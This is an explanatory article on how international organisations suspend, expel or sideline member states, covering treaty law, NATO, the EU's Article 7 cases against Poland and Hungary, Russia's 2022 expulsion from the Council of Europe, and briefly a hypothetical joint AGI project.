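# Suspending or expelling members that turn authoritarian or aggressive

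## How an international body can remove or sideline a member

International organisations are bodies that states set up by treaty for shared purposes, such as defending one another, regulating trade or running a laboratory. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing in Good Authority, count a body as a formal organisation if it has at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat. Researchers have catalogued 534 of them. Members tend to stay for decades, longer than most governments last. A state may join as a peaceful democracy and later acquire a government that jails its opponents or invades a neighbour, while its diplomats still vote on the budget and read confidential papers. The other members then have to decide whether they want to remove it and whether they have any way to do so.

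They can choose from several measures, and one state can sometimes forestall them all by leaving:

- Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all membership rights, such as voting or attending meetings, while the state keeps its obligations or can return. An example from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014), in *The Punishment Phase*, is Egypt, which the African Union suspended in July 2013, after the army had removed President Mohamed Morsi, until the country restored constitutional order.
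- Expulsion ends a state's membership against its will, with no promise of return. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland.
- Withdrawal is a state's own decision to leave. In 2022 Russia announced that it was quitting the UN's World Tourism Organization shortly before the other members voted on suspending it.
- Sidelining reduces a member's influence without touching its membership, for example by withholding money or deciding in a smaller group. After the invasion of Ukraine, the International Labour Organization (ILO) halted most of its technical assistance to Russia and stopped inviting it to any meeting where invitations were optional.
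- Non-renewal means letting a fixed-term cooperation agreement expire instead of expelling the partner. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, let its agreement with Russia run out in November 2024.

Organisations and governments often say "expulsion" when they mean suspension, according to Good Authority, and only a handful of expulsions have been permanent. The line between suspension and sidelining is also unclear. In *Outcasting the Aggressor*, the international lawyer Martina Buscemi treats a halt to loans or technical help as a sanction on membership in its own right, because a member that can no longer use an organisation's services has lost one of the basic reasons for belonging.

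### Where the power to remove comes from

The simplest source of the power to suspend or expel a member is a clause in the organisation's charter. Most organisations have no power to expel members, as the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022). The European Union is one of them. Suspension clauses are more common, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found them in just 34% of the 229 charters they searched. Only 18 of the 229 had a suspension clause and also mentioned democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Some of the other suspension clauses apply solely to unpaid dues.

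If the charter has no rule for suspending or expelling a member, the other members have to rely on the general law of treaties, since a charter is itself a treaty. The main text is the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Its Articles 54 and 57 let the parties end or suspend a treaty if they all consent, which doesn't help when one of them is the target. The remaining option is Article 60, which covers breach.

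Article 60 applies only to a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others may agree unanimously to suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or to terminate it. They can do so among all the parties or only between themselves and the offender. The second option would amount to suspending or expelling a member. The offender has no vote, and any other party can block the decision by withholding its agreement.

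A state acting alone can do less. It may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender if the breach specially affects it. If the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own performance. A disarmament treaty is an example, because one state's secret rearmament removes the others' reason for staying disarmed.

Members can lose this right if they delay. Under Article 45, a state may no longer invoke a breach if, knowing the facts, it has agreed that the treaty continues or has behaved as though it accepted that. Democratic backsliding (a government's weakening of elections, courts, media or rights) usually takes years, and partners who carry on as normal during that time weaken their own legal case.

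Lawyers disagree about whether Article 60 can be used to remove a member. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, a summary for the European Parliament, attributes the idea that it can to "some experts" only. Buscemi doubts it for three reasons. First, Article 60 is meant to restore the balance between parties after one breaks a treaty, whereas the organisations that acted against Russia in 2022 were trying to make it stop a war. Second, it is far from clear that invading Ukraine violated, for example, a convention on marine science. Third, Article 60 requires unanimity.

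Buscemi lists five organisations that restricted Russia's participation in 2022 although their rules had no specific provision for doing so. One was the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, whose convention allows members to take away another member's rights only for failure to pay. It suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The ILO's governing body voted 42 to 2, with 8 abstentions, which would not have been unanimous even without counting Russia.

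The organisations could argue that these were countermeasures, meaning steps that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another party's breach. But the UN's legal experts would let an organisation use countermeasures against a member only if its rules are consistent with that, and none of these organisations claimed to be using them. The legal question will probably stay open, because a suspended member usually has no court to appeal to. In practice, then, a missing clause matters less than it seems to when a large majority wants to act, but it matters a great deal when members are divided, because those who would rather do nothing can say that the law prevents them from acting.

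### NATO's missing clause

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has no provision for suspending or expelling a member. Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?*, a 2019 article prompted by Turkey's military operation in Syria, describes how the founders considered one. During the 1948 negotiations, Canada proposed letting the alliance's council suspend or expel a member, mainly with a communist takeover in mind. The other governments did not want to argue about how the council would vote, so they dropped the idea. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators in 1949 that such a clause "indicates you are rather doubtful about them before you start". He also expected any ally that turned communist to leave voluntarily.

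The Just Security article argues that Article 60 fills the gap. The allies commit themselves to democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law in the preamble and Article 2 of the North Atlantic Treaty. A government that systematically destroyed these would be violating something essential to the treaty's purpose, and the remaining allies could remove it by a unanimous decision of the council. This reading is reasonable, but the alliance's history counts against it. The other founding members included Portugal, then a dictatorship, for strategic reasons, which makes it hard to argue that democracy was essential to the treaty.

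The question came up again in April 2026 over a Pentagon email that reportedly suggested suspending Spain from NATO, after Spain had refused to let American aircraft use its bases or airspace to attack Iran (Muller, 2026, *Spain responds to reported US plans to punish NATO allies*). An alliance official replied that the treaty "does not foresee any provision" for suspension or expulsion (quoted in Zadorozhnyy, *Trump cannot expel NATO members over Iran stance, alliance official says*). *Can a country ever be suspended from NATO?* (Murray, 2026) went further and called suspension legally impossible.

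That is right about Spain but slightly too strong as a general statement, given Article 60. Allies have no duty to support a war that one of them starts outside the treaty area, so Spain had broken no obligation. The German government also said straight away that Spain's membership was not in question, which alone would have prevented unanimity.

In practice, allies sideline a member rather than expel it. France, Germany and Norway reportedly stopped selling military equipment to Turkey in 2019, but Turkey's NATO membership did not change. Otherwise, allies tend to wait for the member's next government.

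### What a removal clause has to settle

Founders who do write a clause face similar choices, starting with what triggers the procedure. According to a University of Toronto comparison, the African Union's trigger is a government coming to power by unconstitutional means. A coup happens on a specific date, which leaves little room for dispute. Many charters instead require a violation to be gross, serious or persistent, and a government that takes over the courts one appointment at a time can dispute for years whether its conduct meets that standard.

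The decision then falls to the full membership, a smaller council, or one acting on the other's recommendation. The required majority varies. Among the 78 suspension clauses that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tabulated, 13 required a two-thirds majority, seven a simple majority, six a three-quarters majority and four consensus. In 35, suspension was automatic or the voting rule was unclear.

The size of the required majority can matter less than whether the accused state gets a vote. Unanimity among the other members is difficult to reach, and it is close to impossible if the accused must also agree. The table compares some of these rules, including NATO's position if Article 60 applies.

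| Body | Trigger | Who decides | Does the accused have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations (expulsion) | Violating any covenant of the League | Its Council, with every other member represented there agreeing | No |
| Arab League (expulsion) | Failing to fulfil obligations under its charter | Its Council, unanimously | No |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (any measure) | Serious breach of its charter, or non-compliance | Summit of leaders, by consensus | Yes |
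| United Nations (expulsion) | Persistently violating the Charter's principles | General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Yes, and permanent Council members have a veto |
| NATO (no clause) | Material breach of the treaty | All the other allies, unanimously | No |

A state that loses its vote does not always get a hearing. Under the Council of Europe's procedure, the accused government has no right to reply and cannot appeal. Magliveras, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, criticises this as a poor fit for an organisation devoted to the rule of law.

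Finally, the organization must choose which duties survive. States that the African Union suspends must keep paying their contributions and obeying its binding decisions, even though they lose the benefits of membership. An expelled state loses its rights as a member but also its duties, apart from those it would owe under international law anyway. Many lawyers prefer suspension partly because the other members keep some hold over the state, at least for as long as it chooses to remain.

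The United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, to suspend or expel a member. Article 5 covers suspension of a member against which the Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action, and Article 6 covers expulsion of a member that has persistently violated the Charter's principles. The Security Council, a body of 15 states, must first recommend either step, and the Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto in the Council, so any one of them can block a suspension or expulsion.

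Russia can therefore veto any recommendation to remove it, so the Assembly cannot simply vote it out, as Inter Press Service explained in 2022. Russia could also veto the enforcement action that must come before Article 5 can be used. In practice, both articles can be used only against a state that has no veto and is not protected by a state that has one.

In April 2022 the General Assembly partly avoided the veto by suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council, a separate UN body whose founding resolution has its own suspension rule. The vote was 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia then gave up its Human Rights Council seat but kept its place on the Security Council.

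### The harder case of a joint AGI project

Governments might one day have to decide whether to remove or sideline a member of an organisation that builds artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. In a joint AGI project, several governments would pool money, computing power and scientists instead of racing each other to build AGI first. They would oversee the project together, deciding what to build and who may use it. The attraction is that no single state would control the result. But the project would have to last for years, and in that time any member could elect, or fall to, a government that the others would never have admitted.

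Removing that member would be harder than anything described so far. An organisation can withdraw a vote, a seat, a loan or an invitation by ceasing to provide it, but it cannot take back knowledge the member already has. Engineers who had worked on the project would go home knowing which training methods worked and which did not. If their government had also obtained a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, it could run the system on its own chips even after being expelled. Expulsion would also end its duties under the treaty, including any duty to admit inspectors or follow the project's safety rules. Suspension would formally preserve those duties, but only if the suspended government agreed to stay. In 2022, Russia responded to suspension, or the prospect of it, by announcing its departure from three bodies.

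## The European Union's Article 7 against Poland and Hungary

The European Union has 27 member states, which share a single market, a common budget and a body of law that takes precedence over their own. Unlike NATO, it has a written procedure for dealing with a member that violates the Union's founding values. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other members suspend some of that state's rights, including its vote, but not expel it. A state can leave only by its own decision, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

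EU institutions have opened the Article 7 procedure twice, against Poland in 2017 and against Hungary in 2018. Neither country lost any rights. In both cases, the procedure dragged on until voters replaced the government.

Four institutions take part in the Article 7 procedure. The European Commission is the EU's executive and proposes most of its laws. The Council brings together one minister from each government. The European Council, despite the similar name, is the summit of presidents and prime ministers. The European Parliament has about 720 elected members, who sit in party groups rather than by country.

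### Three votes, each with its own majority

Article 7 protects the values that the treaty sets out in Article 2, such as democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. It provides for three decisions:

1. The Council can find a "clear risk of a serious breach" of these values. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose this. Ministers must first hear the accused government, and they may send it recommendations. The finding needs four-fifths of the member states and the Parliament's consent.
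2. The European Council can find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. One third of the member states or the Commission can propose this, but the Parliament cannot. The leaders must be unanimous, and the Parliament must again consent.
3. Once the leaders have found a breach, the Council can suspend some of the state's rights by a qualified majority. Here that means 72% of the participating states, with 65% of their combined population.

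The accused state has no vote on any of these decisions and does not count towards the total. In a union of 27, a finding of risk therefore requires 21 of the other 26 governments. A finding of breach must be unanimous among the 26, though abstentions do not block it. The suspension itself requires 19, if they represent enough people. The hardest vote to win is therefore the one on breach, which comes before any decision on a penalty. The treaty doesn't require a finding of risk first, so the Commission or a group of states could in principle go straight to the leaders for a finding of breach.

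Article 7 allows the EU to suspend some of a member state's rights, but the only right it specifies is the government's vote in the Council. The suspended state must still meet all its obligations, and the Council has to consider how a suspension would affect ordinary people and companies. A suspended Hungary would probably have kept trading in the single market and applying EU law, including new laws it could not vote on. Journalists and officials often call Article 7 the EU's "nuclear option", which exaggerates its effect.

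### Poland, 2017 to 2024

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) took office in 2015 and began bringing the country's highest courts under political control. On 20 December 2017 the Commission asked the Council to find a clear risk of a serious breach, the first use of Article 7. Ministers held hearings over the next few years but never voted.

PiS lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and a coalition led by Donald Tusk took office that December. The new government presented a plan to restore the independence of the courts. In 2024 the Commission released €137 billion in frozen EU funds and closed the case.

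Maurice (2026) argues in *Hungary after Orbán?*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, that the Commission acted too early. Tusk's plan depended on people who did not want to cooperate. The coalition lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution, and two successive presidents aligned with PiS obstructed its reforms. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, yet the tribunal remained unreformed in April 2026. The council that oversees judicial appointments was also still operating, although the Court of Justice considers that Poland set it up unlawfully. About a third of serving Polish judges, including 60% of those on the Supreme Court, had been appointed through it.

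Maurice argues that the "clear risk" that justified the case against Poland may never have gone away. The Commission could legally reopen the case or freeze the money again. But that would punish Tusk's government for failing to undo what its opponents had done, so the threat has little force.

### Hungary, from 2018

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, which governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, put political pressure on courts and the media and tailored the electoral law to its advantage, while its allies took control of parts of the economy. On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 448 to 197 to begin the Article 7 procedure against Hungary, following a report by the Dutch member Judith Sargentini.

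Forty-eight members of the European Parliament abstained from the vote to trigger Article 7 against Hungary, and Hungary argued in court that their abstentions should have counted as votes cast. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and would have failed if abstentions had been included. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that abstentions do not count.

The case then went to the Council and stayed there. Ministers had discussed it eight times by May 2025, according to the Euronews article *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* (Zsiros, 2025). At these hearings Hungary normally described the state of its rule of law, and the other ministers could raise issues and ask questions. They never voted on whether a clear risk existed. The *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) points out that they did not even send Hungary the recommendations that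 Article 7 allows at this stage, which need no finding of guilt. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation in Budapest, wrote the report with other Hungarian civil society groups.

Members of the Parliament grew increasingly angry about the delay. In 2022 its civil liberties committee voted by 47 to 10, with 2 abstentions, for a draft report calling Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". The committee added that the Council would itself breach the rule of law if it delayed further (European Parliament's *Hungary*). Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, the French member who had taken over the file from Sargentini, called the lack of progress a "fiasco" when she left office in 2024 (Agence Europe's *Rule of law in Hungary*). When a delegation visited Budapest in April 2025, one of its members described the Hungarian officials as openly hostile (bne IntelliNews' *LIBE's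 fact-finding delegation in rule of law visit met with hostility*, 2025).

On 25 November 2025 the full Parliament asked the Commission and the member states to move to the second decision, in which the leaders judge whether Hungary had committed a serious and persistent breach. The vote was 415 to 193, with 28 abstentions (European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*). The Parliament had to ask because it cannot propose that finding itself. Orbán was still in office, and Hungary still had its EU voting rights, at the election the following April.

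By then other governments had begun to work around Hungary. Diplomats told Politico in March 2026 that the EU was keeping the country out of sensitive talks for fear of leaks to Russia. The other governments could withhold sensitive papers from Hungary informally, whereas taking away its minister's vote under Article 7 would not have protected that information.

### How one ally can block the procedure

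Under Article 7, the only finding that can lead to a member's suspension requires the agreement of every government except the accused. The accused is excluded because no government should judge its own case, but the rule fails when two governments are in trouble at once. Poland and Hungary could each veto the finding against the other.

Both governments said they would use their veto to protect each other from sanctions. Orbán promised in July 2017, five months before the Polish case formally opened, that Hungary would use every legal means to protect Poland. After the Parliament's vote in September 2018, Poland's foreign ministry said that Poland would oppose any sanctions on Hungary.

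The American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed getting round this by moving against both countries together and excluding both from both votes. This makes sense as policy, since two governments accused of the same conduct are hardly impartial judges of each other, but its legality is doubtful. The treaties exclude only "the Member State in question", in the singular, and a court might well have held that this did not cover Hungary when the leaders were judging Poland. The other governments never tried the proposal.

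The two vetoes are only part of the explanation, because they applied only to the leaders' finding of a breach. A finding of clear risk needed a four-fifths majority, so at least six governments had to withhold their support to stop it. In Hungary's case, they apparently did. A diplomat told Zsiros in May 2025 that there was no clear majority for either step.

It is harder to establish why so many held back. One likely reason is that a finding of risk carries no penalty. If everyone expects a veto at the next stage, the first vote will probably achieve nothing except a public quarrel with a partner whose help they will need on other matters. Party loyalty also played a part. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance with the largest group in the Parliament, and Maurice writes that the EPP protected Orbán until he left it in 2021.

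Hungary still had protection after Tusk took office in December 2023 and ended the Polish veto. Zsiros recounts that the next month Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, pledged that as long as he led the government he would stop the EU from punishing any country that defended its sovereignty. Slovakia was not under an Article 7 procedure, so even Scheppele's plan would not have removed Fico's vote. A rule of unanimity minus one fails whenever the accused government has one reliable ally, and it will often have one in a union of 27 governments that each face elections every few years.

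### Withholding money

The EU had more success by withholding money from its budget, which it did through several legal routes. Poland and Hungary both receive more from the budget than they pay in, and the other members can withhold money without a unanimous vote.

The EU's best-known financial measure is the conditionality regulation of 16 December 2020. It lets the Council suspend payments to a member state when breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget, or seriously risk affecting it, in a sufficiently direct way. Rigged public contracts can meet that test because the EU often pays for them. A state broadcaster that campaigns for the ruling party usually doesn't, even if it badly harms democracy. The Commission proposes a suspension, and the Council approves it by an ordinary qualified majority of 55% of the states with 65% of the population. The accused state can vote, but it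 needs at least three others to form a blocking minority.

A second set of conditions applied to the EU's Covid-19 recovery fund. Hungary's share was €10.4 billion, including €6.5 billion in grants. The Commission would pay nothing until Hungary had met 27 "super-milestones", which covered corruption, public procurement, the independence of judges and the auditing of EU money. It could assess the rest of the plan, which had 368 milestones and targets in all, only after Hungary had met these.

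The EU also set conditions on cohesion funds, its regional development money. Some of these payments depended on changes to a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition, and others on academic freedom and the right to asylum. Maurice calculates that by April 2026 the EU was blocking a total of about €18 billion in funds for Hungary.

Separately, the Court of Justice fined Hungary €1 million a day from June 2024 for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. No government had to vote on the fine, and the Commission could deduct the money from Hungary's EU payments. The fines came to more than €600 million by the April 2026 election. At €1 million a day, they would take almost fifty years to reach €18 billion.

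| Measure | Who decides | What it takes | Can one friendly government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of a clear risk | Council, with the Parliament's consent | Four-fifths of the other states | No |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | European Council, with the Parliament's consent | All the other states | Yes |
| Suspension of voting rights | Council, after a finding of breach | 72% of the other states, with 65% of their population | No, but it could already have blocked the finding |
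| Suspension of payments under the 2020 regulation | Council, on the Commission's proposal | 55% of all states, with 65% of the population | No |
| Daily fine | Court of Justice, at the Commission's request | A court judgment | No |

In November 2020, Poland and Hungary blocked the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund to try to stop a regulation tying EU funds to the rule of law. They failed, but the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary that April, just after Orbán had won another election.

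Orbán's veto remained useful to him. In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, less than the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed. In the same round of bargaining, Hungary dropped its objections to an aid package for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. A year later the Commission released about €10 billion the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to obstruct Ukraine's application to join the EU. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, but the Parliament disagreed and challenged the decision in the Court of Justice (Eunews 2025).

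The main weakness of financial pressure on a state that is still a full member is that the state can use its vote to get money back. Article 7 was supposed to take away Hungary's vote but didn't, so Orbán could use that vote to recover some of the money. In November 2025, the European Parliament condemned the use of vetoes to extract concessions on the rule of law. It asked the Commission for further measures affecting "some or even all" of Hungary's funding, but rejected a Greens amendment that would have asked specifically for 100%, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary over respect for fundamental values*.

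### Did the money work, or did voters?

Both governments passed laws to obtain EU funds, but it is hard to find a comparable change that followed from an Article 7 hearing. In 2022, with its recovery funds on hold and a daily fine to pay, Poland's PiS government abolished a disciplinary chamber that had been punishing judges. The Commission later cited measures adopted under PiS as part of its case for closing the Polish Article 7 procedure. In Hungary, Orbán's government reformed the judiciary to gain access to EU funds.

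These concessions were limited. PiS replaced its disciplinary chamber with another body, which did not satisfy the Commission. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee writes that Orbán's judicial reform ran into problems once judges had to work with it. In July 2025 the Commission found that Hungary had made no progress on all but one of its key recommendations from the previous year, a finding that the European Parliament (2025) cited in a resolution. Hungary also permanently lost about €1 billion in cohesion funds at the end of 2024, and again at the end of 2025, because it had not met the conditions in time.

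A ruling party that relies on friendly courts, broadcasters and contractors to stay in power will forgo a great deal of money to keep them, as Orbán did. The larger changes came only after PiS and Fidesz had lost elections, so there is a case for crediting the voters.

The two explanations overlap, because the missing money became an election issue. Orbán's challenger, Péter Magyar, presented restoring the rule of law partly as a way to unlock EU funds for public services and economic growth. Some Hungarians may have voted for him for that reason. Others were tired of corruption or of a government that had been in office for 16 years. Hungarians had re-elected Orbán comfortably in April 2022, when the Commission was already refusing to approve the country's recovery plan. Two lost elections are too few to show how much the money mattered.

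Freezing EU funds did little to change Orbán's behaviour, but there is better evidence that it influenced Magyar's government afterwards. The frozen funds gave the new Hungarian government a list of what to do and a strong reason to hurry. The recovery fund expires at the end of 2026, and states had until 31 August to meet their milestones, which left the government under four months. Within weeks, it applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, began a review of secret public contracts and announced new rules on officials' declarations of assets.

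Financial conditions still have limits. They work on states that depend on EU money and still hold elections that an opposition can win. Germany, which pays in far more than it gets back, would have much less to lose. They also leave out much of what Article 7 covers. The Helsinki Committee's report covers 13 areas of concern, including the electoral system, the way parliament makes laws and the treatment of Roma. Some of these fall outside the EU's other procedures altogether, so a government could meet the financial conditions without addressing them.

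### Closing the Hungarian case

Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in the election of 12 April 2026, and Magyar became prime minister in May. Tisza can therefore amend the constitution by itself, which removes one of the obstacles Tusk faced in Poland. The Helsinki Committee also sees a risk in this majority, because Fidesz used the same kind to dismantle Hungary's checks and balances. The committee does not want democracy to depend on the self-restraint of whichever party next holds such a majority.

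In late May the new government reached a political agreement with the Commission on the frozen funds. The agreement included several anti-corruption measures. Euronews later reported that the government said it had met every condition for its full recovery allocation of about €10 billion. Before the election, Maurice had thought this highly unlikely.

The Article 7 case is legally separate from the dispute over EU money, and Magyar wanted to end both. After meeting Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, in June, he said that the procedure could end in October. Metsola said only that the Parliament was still assessing whether there were grounds to close the file (bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026)). The Helsinki Committee had already said that it would be premature to decide at that month's Council hearing. It argued that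 new laws were only a beginning and that the governments would need to see how officials and judges applied them.

Maurice had recommended that the EU agree a binding plan with the new government and release money in stages as Hungary carried out each part, instead of paying everything at once as it had in Poland. If a reform proved politically impossible in the short term, the EU could adjust the timetable. If the government stopped trying, the EU could suspend payments again. The plan addresses both the risk that strict conditions can ruin a reforming government and the risk that generous ones can leave the EU unable to hold it to its promises. It would require the Commission to stay strict with a political ally, since Tisza belongs to the EPP, as do Tusk's party and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

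Article 7 has no such gradual exit. The Commission had started the Polish case, so it could withdraw it on its own authority. Parliament started the Hungarian case, and closing it takes a two-thirds vote in Parliament, according to *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026). MEPs planned a fact-finding mission to Hungary for late October, followed by a report. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads on the file, expected to have the report ready in early 2027. Her checklist included repealing the law on homosexuality and gender transition, which Magyar's government had not promised to do.

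Genovese puts the majority needed to close the procedure at 480 of the Parliament's 719 members. The EPP has 184 seats, and three groups further to the right, which always regarded the procedure as interference in national politics, together have almost 200. That would leave them about 100 votes short. The Greens and the Left might oppose closure, so the outcome would depend on the Socialists and the liberal group, Renew Europe.

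But 480 votes are needed only if every member votes. The treaties do not specify whether the 2018 rule, under which abstentions don't count, also applies to withdrawing a case. If it does, about 380 votes in favour would be enough as long as no more than about 190 members voted against, and the Socialists could let the case end by abstaining.

Members from Tisza and Fidesz clashed on 24 November 2026 during a Parliament debate on restoring the rule of law in Hungary (Index's *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők* (2026)). Before the debate, the EPP had declared that Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's core values and that it was time to end the proceedings (EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026)). The Socialists disagreed, and by 7 December they were demanding further democratic reforms from Magyar's government. By then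 the question had also become tied to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). Sandro Gozi, a Renew member, had warned before the autumn session that unless the procedure ended because of real changes, people would think "it is just a political decision".

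## Russia's removal from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the EU, though people often confuse it with the EU's Council and European Council. Its members include every EU country, as well as Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Ten governments founded it in 1949, and Russia joined in February 1996. On 16 March 2022, 20 days after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia became the first member the organisation had expelled.

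The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their ambassadors, takes the binding decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments and mostly gives advice. The European Court of Human Rights (ECHR), the best-known part of the organisation, hears complaints from individuals and governments under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that only Council of Europe members can join. The Committee of Ministers checks whether governments carry out the Court's judgments and pay the compensation it awards.

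### How Articles 3, 7 and 8 work together

Article 3 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) obliges every member to accept the rule of law and human rights and to "collaborate sincerely and effectively" in the organisation's work. Under Article 7, a member can withdraw by notifying the Secretary General. It leaves at the end of that financial year if it gives notice in the first nine months, and at the end of the next one otherwise.

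If a member has seriously violated Article 3, Article 8 allows the Committee of Ministers to suspend its rights of representation and ask it to withdraw under Article 7. If the state does not comply, the Committee may decide that it has ceased to be a member, from whatever date the Committee chooses.

These decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and the votes in favour must come from a majority of all the members. The accused state keeps its vote until it is suspended, but this rarely matters under this rule. When the Committee suspended Russia, 42 states voted in favour and only Russia and Armenia voted against, according to *Expelling Oceania* (2022), a newsletter from the European Stability Initiative, a think tank. Turkey abstained, and Serbia and Azerbaijan were absent. With 44 votes cast, 30 would have been enough. Under the EU's unanimity rule, Armenia alone could have stopped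 the suspension.

### From suspension to expulsion in 2022

Csúri (2022), in *Russian Federation Ceases to be a Member of the CoE*, lists the main steps:

- **24 February:** Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member.
- **25 February:** The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation.
- **1 March:** The Court ordered Russia to refrain from attacking civilians, homes, schools and hospitals in Ukraine. Russia did not obey.
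- **10 March:** The Committee asked the Assembly for its opinion on going further under Article 8.
- **15 March:** The Assembly declared that Russia could no longer be a member. On the same day, Russia notified the Secretary General that it was withdrawing and intended to leave the Convention as well.
- **16 March:** The Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect.

At first, the governments seemed willing to stop at suspension, which all 27 EU states had voted for. On 2 March the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in *Decision by the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers* (2022) that the decision was not an expulsion and that keeping the Convention's protection was in Russian citizens' interest. Eight days later, the Committee began consulting on expulsion.

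The Assembly voted 216 to 0, with 3 abstentions, according to Ukrinform's *PACE votes for excluding Russia from Council of Europe*. In the opinion it adopted, *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022), the Assembly also asked the other members to keep the organisation solvent if Russia stopped paying, a sensible precaution because Russia had stopped paying before.

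### Russia's attempt to leave first

Russia's notice of withdrawal arrived in the middle of the Assembly's debate. Agence Europe's *Russian Federation officially excluded* describes it as an attempt to short-circuit the expulsion. Late that evening, the organisation's leaders announced that they would still proceed under Article 8 alone, and the Committee moved its meeting from 17 to 16 March. By the afternoon of the 16th, the Russian flag outside the building and the plaque recording the date Russia joined were gone.

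Article 8 lets the Committee end a state's membership only if the state has failed to comply with a request to withdraw. The Assembly had advised the Committee to make that request first, but the Committee never did, and Russia had already announced that it was leaving. Mantilla Blanco (2022) argues in *A Backdoor Exit from the European Convention on Human Rights* that Article 7 should therefore have governed the departure, which would have kept Russia a member, though a suspended one, until 31 December 2022.

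The ambassadors disagreed. According to Agence Europe, they held that they had started the Article 8 procedure on 25 February and that any later notice was invalid. Their formal decision, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2* (2022), mentions the notice and then ends Russia's membership without explaining how the notice affected that decision. Mantilla Blanco's reading is closer to the text of the Statute. The ambassadors' reading would stop a state facing expulsion from choosing when it leaves. No court settled the matter, and Russia had no reason to take it to one.

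The choice of article changed little in practice because Russia had already lost its seats. The Committee expelled Russia in March, so it owed dues for two and a half months of 2022 instead of twelve. Mantilla Blanco thinks that a departure under Article 7 would also have kept Russia bound by the Convention until the end of December. The Court instead applied the Convention's six-month notice period and held that Russia was bound until 16 September. The Committee mainly gained a public record that it had expelled Russia and that Russia had not simply resigned.

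That record mattered to both sides. Buscemi explains that withdrawal lets a government save face and tell a more flattering story at home. Greece had avoided suspension this way half a century earlier. Army officers seized power there in 1967, and their regime withdrew on 12 December 1969 while the Committee was considering whether to suspend Greece. Because the notice came in the last quarter of the year, Greece formally remained a member until 31 December 1970, although its obligations under the Convention ended that June. It rejoined in November 1974, a few months after the dictatorship collapsed.

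The Greek regime resigned before the other members had imposed any penalty, and Russia resigned 18 days after its suspension. Neither government changed its conduct in order to stay. A threat of expulsion works only on a government that values its membership more than what it would have to give up to keep it, and a military regime or a government at war may have very little left to gain from a human rights organisation.

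### The years of hesitation, 2014 to 2019

The speed of Russia's removal in March 2022 seems more surprising given the Council's response over the previous eight years. After Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia kept its seat and vote in the Committee of Ministers, which did not use Article 8. News reports sometimes wrongly call the Assembly's action Russia's first suspension from the Council of Europe.

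Russia then put pressure on the organisation. According to *Russia in the Council of Europe*, its delegation stayed away from the Assembly in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and Moscow stopped paying its budget contributions in mid-2017. Under Article 9 of the Statute, the Committee can suspend a member that does not pay, and since 1994 the ministers have agreed to apply this after two years of arrears. Russia would have reached that point in mid-2019. In June 2019 the Assembly restored the delegation's voting rights, and Russia started paying again.

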